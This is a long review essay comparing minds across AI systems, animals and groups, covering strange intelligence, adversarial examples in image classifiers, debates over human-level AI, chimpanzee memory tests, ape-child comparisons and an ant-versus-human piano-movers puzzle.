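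Pluralism risks defining intelligence so broadly that the word no longer distinguishes anything. If intelligence is whatever allows a creature to succeed in its own environment, every surviving species has it. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that researchers could then ask about more specific properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others. Desmond and Haslam come close to accepting the problem, calling intelligence a label for a jumble of traits that helped human ancestors, and largely a synonym for being human.

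Chilson and Schwitzgebel fall between the two conceptions. They deny that all minds fit on one scale, but they apply a single definition of intelligence to every mind. This lets them say that a person has more general abilities than a chess program, which a strict pluralist couldn't.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose describing minds by how similar they are to ours instead of ranking them on a scale. A mind has familiar intelligence to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange intelligence to the degree that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either because its structure and origins are so unlike any animal's. A stranger intelligence is not necessarily inferior. What counts as familiar also depends on who "we" are, since a hunter-gatherer and a university professor may each find the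 other's habits of thought unfamiliar.

They also separate outward familiarity (acting as people do) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mechanisms). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe an experiment that illustrates the difference. People and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts, but they used different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

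The philosopher Susan Schneider had already used the term "savant systems" for AI systems that combine superhuman strengths with serious weaknesses. She puts today's chatbots in this category. They are much more general than a chess program, but they are not what she calls strict AGI, meaning AI that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. To meet that standard, developers would have to fix the chatbots' weaknesses and also make them worse at what they do better than people.

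AI might therefore never pass through a humanlike stage. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of two tasks, and successive versions of an AI system score (20, 10), (90, 10) and (90, 95). The first version is worse than the person at both tasks and the last is better at both, but none has a profile close to the person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Schneider's warning that anyone who expects humanlike AI to arrive before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

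Chilson and Schwitzgebel have reservations about the word "savant". It comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a cognitive or developmental disability has an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date. Many autistic people object to the concept because it has encouraged stereotypes about them.

### What one failure or one high score shows

If AI is strange, even very capable systems should sometimes fail at tasks that look trivial. In the post about intelligence graphs, the writer asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and use dozens of languages, for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The writer concluded that no single scale could hold both people and AI. A commenter replied that language models process text in chunks called tokens, which don't correspond neatly to words, so counting words is much harder for them than it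 looks. Another commenter reported that a newer model had managed the task.

Image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures, provide a more systematic case. Researchers have found ways to make adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gives the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, took these as evidence that classifiers don't learn the concepts behind the labels, and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it.

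*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offered another explanation. Pictures contain many patterns that help predict the right label. Some are robust, such as the outline of a cat's ear, which survives small changes to the picture. Non-robust patterns also predict the label well in ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can disrupt them, and people can't make sense of them. A classifier that learns only to get labels right will use both kinds. An adversarial change alters the patterns that people don't notice and leaves the outline of the ear alone.

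*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes two experiments that support this explanation. In the first, researchers trained networks only on adversarial pictures. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until another network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". Although such labels look wrong to a person, the networks learned enough from these pictures to do well on ordinary new ones. In the second, the researchers removed the non-robust patterns from the training pictures. Networks trained on the altered pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary ones, which suggests that the removed patterns had carried real information.

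Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the classifiers respond reasonably, though by an alien process. The experiments show that the errors are systematic, but a predictive pattern can still be a poor basis for a judgement. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust patterns that are tied to features people use from those that are accidents of a particular set of pictures. A classifier that relies on such an accident is like a student who notices that the longest answer in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct. The process may also be less alien than it seems. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* cites an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial pictures, and did well above chance on most of them.

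One absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone, though nobody treats them as proof that people are unintelligent. They suggest that critics who make too much of single errors are assuming the linear model. But one mistake would be weak evidence even on a single scale, because clever people make careless errors.

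Likewise, one high score, such as GPT-4o's on verbal IQ questions, doesn't show that an AI system has broad abilities. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel limit their points about failure and success to a single task or a small range of tasks. Failure across many kinds of task would show that a system's abilities are narrow, and success across many would show that they are broad. The cause of a failure also matters. Trouble with counting words may come from the way a model receives text and affect little else, while a failure to notice contradictions would affect almost any work that involves reasoning.

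### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they look for breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). They say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

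They sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several domains |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

Chen and colleagues say that the leading models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the last. Other researchers at the university found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. In this test, people hold text conversations and try to tell humans from machines. Chen and colleagues also argue that making false statements doesn't disqualify AI models, because people have false memories and biases. Here they agree with Chilson and Schwitzgebel.

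Their use of success as evidence is more open to question. They rely on many kinds of evidence, so they avoid the mistake of generalising from one test. But the Turing test measures outward familiarity in conversation, and olympiad problems are among the tasks language models do best. The verdict might have been different if the expert tier had required learning a job over several months.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, which success on benchmarks doesn't establish. Developers can train models on the benchmarks or on similar material, and the models may then do much worse in slightly different conditions. They also cite modest economic effects, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This economic evidence is less persuasive, because some of it dates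 from 2023, well before the models that Chen and colleagues discuss, and because companies can be slow to adopt even very capable systems.

Two other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the role they play and not by what they are made of. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. We have no such alternative explanation for human behaviour.

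If a full account of a mechanism ruled out intelligence, as Vannacci's argument implies, a complete science of the brain would show that people have none. The known mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests. In Johnson's account, Bergen points out that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged from training.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, objects to the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence. It argues that such intelligence is a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would probably agree, since they deny that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks. But Chen and colleagues and their critics also disagree about how well the models' abilities carry over to unfamiliar conditions, and experiments can test that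 whichever definition people prefer.

### Intelligence and moral standing

People have often treated a ranking of intelligence as a ranking of worth. The New Atlantis, in a sympathetic discussion of Kelly's essay, notes that eugenicists a century ago called for the forced sterilisation of people with low IQ scores, though it adds that believing in a general factor of intelligence doesn't logically commit anyone to such views. It also warns that people may value machines more than humans if they come to regard machines as superior in general intelligence.

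Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two conclusions about the moral standing of AI, one that strengthens the case for it and one that weakens it. If intelligence matters morally for its own sake, a strange mind may deserve moral consideration even though it fails at things any child can do. But intelligence may matter only because it usually accompanies something else, such as sentience, the capacity to have experiences like pleasure and pain. People have learned from humans and other animals to expect the two together, but a highly intelligent AI system may not be sentient.

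## Animals that outperform humans at particular tasks

The idea of ranking minds on one line is much older than AI. The ladder of nature, or *scala naturae*, goes back to Aristotle and arranges living things from the simplest up to humans. Darwin's theory of evolution gave biologists a reason to abandon the ladder, but psychologists who studied animals kept using it for another century. In 1965, for example, M. E. Bitterman compared how fish, turtles, pigeons and other animals learn, and described what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

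William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued in 1969 that animals do not form a single ascending scale. Living species are the tips of branches on an evolutionary tree, and none is a step on the way to another. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about 6 million years ago, and both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook that draws on Hodos and Campbell, gives the example of a line from rat to cat to monkey to human. Such a line suggests that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat, and a clever monkey like a dull human. But cats did not descend from rats, and there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression.

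This argument removes a reason to expect a ranking, but it doesn't rule one out. Cousins can be ranked by height even though they aren't descended from one another. The psychologist Gary Greenberg replied to Hodos and Campbell that evolution does bring improvement and that complexity is a sign of it. He defended a modified ladder made up of levels of complexity. Such levels might put a monkey above a jellyfish without settling whether a crow ranks above a monkey. Researchers have to test living species to find out how their abilities compare.

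### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

The best-known animal to beat people on a mental test is a young chimpanzee, Ayumu. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) worked with three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring, who all learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared briefly in scattered positions before white squares covered them. The test-taker then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Random guessing succeeds on average once in 120 attempts.

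Inoue and Matsuzawa compared nine university students with Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, and his mother Ai, the best of the older ones. The five numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest exposure leaves no time to scan the screen, so the test-taker has to take in all five at a glance. At 650 milliseconds, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, Ayumu and the students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed at nearly 80%. He was also significantly ahead at 430 milliseconds.

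Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. In Live Science's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans*, Matsuzawa says that ordinary people cannot do what the chimpanzees did and suggests that such a memory helps chimpanzees make rapid decisions in the wild.

The evidence was weaker than this conclusion suggests. Only one chimpanzee, Ayumu, beat the students at the timed test. Ai did worse than the average student, and her accuracy fell at shorter exposures, as theirs did. Ayumu was a juvenile, while the students were adults. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare his performance to eidetic imagery, the ability to retain a detailed image of a scene, which they describe as fairly common in children and rarer with age, but they did not test any children.

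The most serious problem with the comparison was that Ayumu had far more practice than the students. He had started learning the numerals at age four and had practised tasks in which they were covered before he took the timed test, while the students were new to it. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the task, whose accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students who did substantially better than Ayumu, and in 2010 they concluded that there was no evidence of superior memory in chimpanzees. The correction spread more slowly than the original claim. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, quotes Cook and Wilson's 2010 criticism and admits to having repeated the claim in 2012.

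Two people are enough to show that human memory can do the task, but too few to show how most people and most chimpanzees would compare after equal training. Equal training is also hard to define, because the students had used numerals since childhood and Ayumu had met them only in these experiments. Even a tie would be some evidence against the ladder of nature, which leads us to expect a chimpanzee to do much worse than a university student on such a test.

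### Memory for buried food

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow that lives in the mountains of western North America, may have a more secure advantage over humans. Each autumn it buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places. Over the following months it finds many of them again by remembering where they are in relation to landmarks. It depends on these seeds to get through the winter and could starve if it forgot where they were.

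This strength fits the nutcracker's ecological niche, the way of life to which its species has adapted. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) lists memory in food-storing birds, navigation in homing pigeons and communication in bees as examples of abilities that evolved to meet particular challenges. This kind of explanation gives no reason to expect the nutcracker to be good at unrelated tasks.

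It is harder to say how far the bird outperforms people, because someone who had to find thousands of buried objects would normally draw a map, and few people have ever had a reason to learn to do it from memory. Practice improved people's scores on Ayumu's test, so it would be rash to assume that a trained person would do badly here.

### Apes and young children on the same tests

An animal's performance on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on others, so Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or judging which of two quantities is larger. The other six concerned dealing with others, such as learning from a demonstration or following someone's gaze. The children could talk, but the researchers tested them years before school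 so that reading, arithmetic and formal teaching would not yet have changed how the children thought.

They were testing two explanations of what makes human minds distinctive. Perhaps larger brains simply make people better at every kind of thinking, in which case the children should have led by a similar margin on physical and social tasks. Or perhaps humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with one another, in which case the children should have led mainly on the social tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for each domain and for some of the tasks:

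| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward after it moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Tracking a reward after its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social tasks, overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
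| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. If Herrmann and colleagues had published only the average of the two domains, the scores would have been 71% for the children, 52% for the chimpanzees and 46% for the orangutans. The full results count against the explanation that children are somewhat better at everything, but a reader who saw only these averages might well draw that conclusion. The gap also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If all 16 tasks count equally, the children lead the chimpanzees by only 69% to 59%, because most of the tasks are physical.

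Whether one group dominates another can depend on how finely the tester divides up the tasks. On the two domain scores, the children dominate the chimpanzees, but on the individual tasks neither group dominates. The children were significantly better at nine tasks, the chimpanzees were significantly better at three (using a stick, combining quantities and tracking a reward after its location changed), and there was no significant difference on the other four.

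The tie on the physical tasks is less certain than it looks because it depends on the stick task, which each participant attempted only once. The chimpanzees' large lead on that task offsets much of the children's lead on the others. Without the stick task, the children average 73% on the physical tasks and the chimpanzees 68%. Learning from a demonstration makes up a third of the social score, and leaving it out cuts the children's lead from 38 points to 20. That is still about four times their lead on the remaining physical tasks, so the main finding holds.

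The meaning of the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is less certain. Herrmann and colleagues note that the children beat the apes on the physical tasks that required working out a cause without handling a tool, so people may have a special ability to reason about hidden causes of every kind, including what others want or know. The tie also doesn't extend to adults, who are far ahead of chimpanzees in mathematics and science. Herrmann and colleagues think this is largely because early social skills let children absorb their culture's existing knowledge. In other studies they cite, dogs did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones.

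### What makes a cross-species test fair

Unequal practice misled the first researchers who compared the chimpanzee Ayumu with people, and unequal motivation can be just as misleading. A rat will work for water and a child for a sticker, but neither would try hard for the course credit that universities offer students. A fair comparison offers each species a reward it wants, even though the rewards then differ.

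Unease with the testers could also lower an animal's score. People ran all of Herrmann and colleagues' tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. The researchers therefore measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so nervousness is unlikely to explain their scores. Having human testers could still have put the apes at a disadvantage, because a chimpanzee may find a human face harder to read than another chimpanzee's.

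A test also has to suit the animal's senses and body. The American Scholar's *Are You Smarter Than My Cat?* gives two examples from the primatologist Frans de Waal. Researchers used mirrors sized for people to test whether elephants recognise their own reflections, and human faces to test how well other primates recognise faces. The essay also notes that tool use, a popular sign of intelligence, may depend on a body that can grip and poke precisely. This matters for the stick task too, since a two-year-old's hands are much less skilled than an adult's.

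The last requirement is a check for shortcuts, ways of getting the right answer without the ability being tested. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Observers suspected a hoax, but Hans succeeded even when his trainer was away, and investigators in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

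Such checks can take years. In 2007, researchers reported that babies who watched a puppet show usually reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012, critics noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they added bouncing to the other scenes, the babies' choices depended on which scenes had bouncing. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the critics' version had made the puppet's goal unclear. In 2024, a repeat of the original experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

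Making a test fairer doesn't always raise the animal's score. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might be only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, the same way and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack human language ability than their failure to speak.

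### Performance and competence in machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people and machines should take care to distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is its underlying knowledge or ability. Performance doesn't always reflect competence. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and to drop their toys because they lack the motor control to hold on.

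Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, one of which is to give machines human limitations. Part of the reason people don't notice the changes in adversarial examples may be that their eyes blur fine detail. Researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for alterations that still made the classifiers label a cat as a dog. The altered cat pictures also looked like dogs to people, at least when shown briefly.

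The second is to give people the limitations of machines, for example by making them choose from a classifier's fixed list of labels. Their answers then agree with the machine's more often than chance. The third is to adapt the task to each side. People's accuracy at recognising an object from a small patch of a picture drops suddenly when the patch shrinks past a certain size. Classifiers' accuracy also drops suddenly when the patches suit classifiers. In earlier tests, which used patches that suited human vision, it seemed to decline gradually, and some researchers took this as a sign of a fundamentally different process.

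These studies concern image classifiers from before 2020, but language models raise similar problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in comparisons often get instructions and practice trials, while models get the questions with no examples. This is the practice problem from the Ayumu study, except that here people have the advantage. A model may also fail to produce an answer in the required form but still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one, which is evidence that it has some of the ability being tested.

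The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. Her paper *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, recommends looking for alternative explanations of a high score, varying the questions, and studying errors as well as successes. Mitchell was still making this case in August 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* reported the view that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition do not yet exist.

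One of Mitchell's studies shows what these methods can add to a score. Beger, Yi and colleagues (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025) tested three AI models on 480 simple puzzles, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People saw the grids as pictures and solved 73% of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% when it received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. When it received them as pictures, it solved 6%, or 29% if it could also write and run code.

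On the text version, o3 was slightly ahead of people, but on the picture version it was far behind. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer, and the rules complicate both results. Mitchell reports that when people solved a puzzle, they gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models working from text. In one puzzle, the solution was to keep the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed a rule based on which colour codes were rarest and then on their numerical order. It got the right answer, but the codes were arbitrary, and the rule could have failed with a different set. With pictures, the models sometimes stated the intended rule but got the answer wrong because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

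The scores therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts in the format where they scored high and understated it in the format where they scored low. This evidence is limited because people had to judge which rules counted as intended. A model's stated rule also might not describe how it reached its answer, although the rule matched the answer in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have improved at visual puzzles.

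*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that AI researchers use the distinction mostly to question a model's successes and seldom to question its failures, although psychologists do both with people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses another bias, "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Herrmann and colleagues' results help correct that idea, since the children followed an adult's gaze less than half the time.

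But someone who wants to defend a system can also blame every failure on the test. Researchers can check this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, as they did with Nim. In an example Firestone gives, researchers trained nine image networks to classify two shapes as the same or different, which is easy for people, and all nine did little better than chance. Poor vision and a restricted list of labels could not explain this, so Firestone treats it as a real difference in ability, at least for networks of that type.

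How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether a model can reason abstractly should set aside its trouble with grid sizes. For an employer who needs it to read diagrams, trouble with pictures is a real weakness whatever its cause. Sühr and colleagues propose replacing human tests with new ones designed for AI. These could measure AI systems better, but a test that only machines can take can't show whether they are ahead of people.

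### How far the comparison with animals goes

Animals are good evidence that one mind can be better than another at one task and worse at the next, and that a test designed for people may measure something different in another kind of mind. Both points apply to AI, because they don't depend on how a mind got its abilities. What AI will be able to do later is a separate question.

Nutcrackers evolved their memory over a long period in which birds that found more of their seeds left more offspring. Nobody can give the species a better grasp of numbers within a year. Training can teach an individual animal a surprising amount, as Ayumu's numerals show, but Nim's failure to learn grammar suggests that the limits can be firm. An animal also has only one body, with the senses and limbs its species evolved.

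Developers have much more freedom. They can pick a task at which a model does badly, collect examples of it and train the next version on them, or connect the model to a camera or a calculator. Firestone describes how image classifiers used to rely on texture where people rely on shape, so they labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Some researchers took this as a crucial divergence between artificial and biological vision. Others then trained networks on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the right label, and those networks classified by shape, which showed that the difference had come from the training pictures and not from a fixed limit of the networks.

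AI systems have something like a niche, because their training shapes what they are good at. GPT-4 learned by predicting text, and Mitchell cites research in which it made more mistakes when the correct answer was a rare sequence of words, even if the task was otherwise equivalent to one it could do. But a company can change the training data for its next model, while a species can't choose to change its niche.

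Training a model on a task it does badly may also raise its score without giving it the general ability. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and several GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When they rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Researchers would need to retest with this kind of variation before concluding that training had fixed a weakness. A failure that persists after developers have tried several times to fix it is better evidence of a lasting limit than one nobody has worked on yet.

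## Ant colonies compared with human groups

Most comparisons of animals with people test individuals, as Herrmann and colleagues did with apes and children. Ants do much of their work in groups, so comparing one ant with one person may give a different result from comparing many ants with a team of people.

Groups and individuals are hard to compare because they usually face different problems. No task suits both a single neuron and a whole brain, for example. *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* (2024), a survey of research on things that move under their own power, recommends puzzles that researchers can build at any size and give to both individuals and groups. The hardest puzzle that a group of a given size can solve would then measure its ability.

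Moving a large object through narrow gaps is a puzzle of this kind, and both ants and humans can attempt it. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), they are the only creatures that regularly cooperate to carry loads much larger than themselves. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used this shared ability to give both species the same test in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. The paper appeared online in December 2024 and was widely covered, often as a win for the ants.

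### The piano-movers puzzle

The test is a version of the "piano-movers" problem from robotics, which is to get an awkwardly shaped object through a cramped space. The solver has to move a T-shaped load across a rectangular area with three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only if the solver turns it in a particular sequence. Most of the obvious moves are wrong, including the most tempting one, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit.

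The researchers built the maze and the load in several sizes with the same proportions. The ants were longhorn crazy ants, a common species about 3 mm long, and they worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. Their load smelled of food and their nest lay beyond the second slit, so they had a reason to pull the load through the maze. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in a group of 26. Their load had wheels, and they held it by handles that measured how hard each person pulled and in what direction.

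Some groups of people could talk freely. Others had to keep silent and make no gestures, and they wore surgical masks and sunglasses so that they couldn't read one another's faces. They could communicate only by pulling on the load, which is also the ants' main way of communicating in this maze. (Ants normally leave scent trails as well, but these are almost useless for this puzzle.)

In the blog post *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, Giancotti quotes the paper at length and reads success rates off its charts, so the human percentages below are approximate.

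| Solver | Limit on attempts | Share that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One ant | None | Very few |
| About 7 ants | None | About half |
| About 80 ants | None | All |
| One person | Under 13 | About 60% |
| Silent group of people | Under 13 | About 17% |
| Group of people free to talk | Under 13 | About 75% |

The table counts ant and human successes differently. The large ant groups solved the puzzle every time, but they had as many attempts as they needed, while the human figures count only solutions in under 13 attempts. Dreyer and colleagues charted success against the number of attempts and the length of the load's path. According to the paper's summary, people did better than ants on average, with a small overlap in which the best ant solvers beat the worst human ones.

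Ranking by time would also be reasonable, and it would change the order of the human solvers. The groups that could talk needed the fewest attempts, but they were much slower than everyone else because of their long discussions.

### How ant groups remember

No ant understands the puzzle, so the improvement from one ant to 80 must come from how the ants affect one another. Dreyer and colleagues simulated ants that follow two rules. An ant that has just taken hold of the load knows where the nest is and pulls towards it. After about ten seconds it starts to follow, pulling in the direction the load is already moving at the point where it holds on. The tendency to follow is stronger in larger groups. The simulated groups performed much as the real ones did, although the rules don't refer to slits, chambers or the shape of the load.

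The rules have different effects in small and large groups. If seven ants pull equally hard, a newcomer supplies a seventh of the force and can easily turn the load. Among 80 ants it supplies just over 1%, so the load keeps moving in the same direction. A large group therefore holds its direction for longer than any of its members could remember it, and Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as the group's short-term memory.

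Persistence helps when the load hits a wall. A load carried by many ants slides along the wall until it comes to an opening, whereas one carried by only a few bounces about almost at random, returns to places it has already been and gets stuck in dead ends. Sliding along the wall resembles a well-known method for getting out of a maze, keeping your right hand on the wall as you walk. Someone who follows that method strictly can go round in circles forever, but the ants escape such loops because they sometimes drift away from the wall and hit it again somewhere else.

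This can fairly be called "memory" in the sense that the direction of the load carries information about what the group was doing a moment ago, which the group uses to search better. But the group can't use that information for anything else, and the memory lasts only as long as the ants keep pulling. A person who remembers the first slit can think about it later or describe it to a friend.

Earlier experiments on the same species support this account. *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals* found that carriers coordinate their pulling while single ants with fresh information steer the whole group for a short time. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) found that when an obstacle blocks the direct route to the nest, the carriers switch from pulling straight towards the nest to swinging the load from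 side to side, which helps it get round. A mathematical model that combined informed and uninformed ants reproduced both kinds of motion without any ant having to sense the obstacle.

The knowledge of individual ants still matters. CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* reports that collective motion helps a group carry its load across rocky ground, but a group relying on this alone would stay stuck in dead ends. Single ants that know the way home pull the group out. The title's reference to consciousness goes well beyond this evidence, which concerns only navigation.

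More ants don't always help, either. Popular Science's *Crazy Ants Cooperate To Carry Food* describes an experiment in which researchers gave the ants an unusually large object. So many ants joined in that newcomers could no longer change the group's direction, and the group failed to get round obstacles. So the persistence that helps 80 ants in one maze can trap a larger group in another. Other species may also gain less from numbers. *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport* found that larger groups of the desert ant *Novomessor cockerelli* were less likely to break up but carried their loads no faster.

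### Why silent groups of people did worse

A person working alone can picture a move before making it and rule out moves that won't work. People in the experiment therefore tried fewer options than the ants and took more direct routes between them. The silent groups contained the same kind of people but succeeded far less often than individuals did.

The force-measuring handles showed that a few people in these groups pulled first and the load moved in the direction of their combined pull, which amounts to a majority vote among those few. Once it moved, everyone else pulled the same way, much as the ants do.

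Voting of this kind strengthens the more common opinion, whether or not it is right. Suppose a point in the maze offers two possible moves, and each person has a 40% chance of preferring the correct one. If seven people choose independently and the majority wins, the group makes the correct move only 29% of the time, and with 25 people this falls to 15%. If each person had a 60% chance of being right, the figures would be 71% and 85%. Obvious moves work badly in this puzzle, so at its hardest points each person is more likely to be wrong than right, and voting makes the group do worse than one person would alone.

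This arithmetic assumes that people pull towards the move they believe in, but Dreyer and colleagues suspect that many did not. In passages that Giancotti quotes, they suggest that people who can't discuss a problem want to agree quickly, so they back the option they expect others to choose. If everyone does this, the group may settle on a move that most members privately think is wrong. Poor visibility may also have contributed, because someone at one side of a large load can't see the whole maze. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause mattered.

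Groups that could talk usually did so for tens of seconds before moving anything. This gave people time to argue for less obvious but more accurate moves, and it removed the disadvantage of working in a group. But the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that these groups performed only about as well as their average member and no better than their best one.

The talking groups could have done much better. If each person has a 60% chance of solving the puzzle alone, independently of the others, then a group of six has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.4⁶) of including at least one person who could solve it. A group that always identified such a person and followed their instructions would almost never fail, but the talking groups failed about a quarter of the time. Dreyer and colleagues think such groups tend to adopt a leader but are not good at picking a competent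 one.

### The headlines and the result

The title of the Times of Israel's *In real-life version of the 'piano movers puzzle,' ants won* gives the popular reading, that ants beat humans. The subheading of Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* (2025) also describes a group of ants beating a group of humans at problem solving. PBS's *The Intelligence Test Where Ants Beat Humans* says that 80 ants can beat 16 people, although the published human group sizes were six to nine and 26.

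The ants sometimes won such contests, so "can beat" is literally true, but it is misleading because they mostly did worse than even the silent groups. Those groups were the weakest human solvers and had to work without speech, gestures or facial expressions. Individual people did far better than individual ants.

Ants did better in larger groups, while people who couldn't talk did worse in groups than alone. Despite these opposite effects of group size, people could still have outperformed ants at every size tested.

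The ants also had more room to improve, because hardly any lone ants could solve the puzzle, whereas people working alone usually solved it. Almost any coordination among the ants would therefore look impressive. A harder maze might show larger gains for human groups, since one person would more often miss something that another noticed.

A group's success can come partly from working together and partly from simply having more members. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* describes a way to separate the two. The researchers tested these small monkeys alone, pooled their scores into imaginary groups and compared these with real groups. The real groups solved more problems and solved them faster, mainly because their members kept trying for longer.

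A similar calculation for the ants requires assuming how often a lone ant succeeds. If the figure were 2%, at least one of seven ants working separately would succeed 13% of the time, and at least one of 80 would succeed 80% of the time. The real groups of seven succeeded about half the time, so their numbers alone would not explain the result. The comparison is less clear for the groups of 80, but they shared one load and could not make 80 separate tries. Given this and the simulations, most of the improvement probably came from coordination.

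### Later experiments with ants and people

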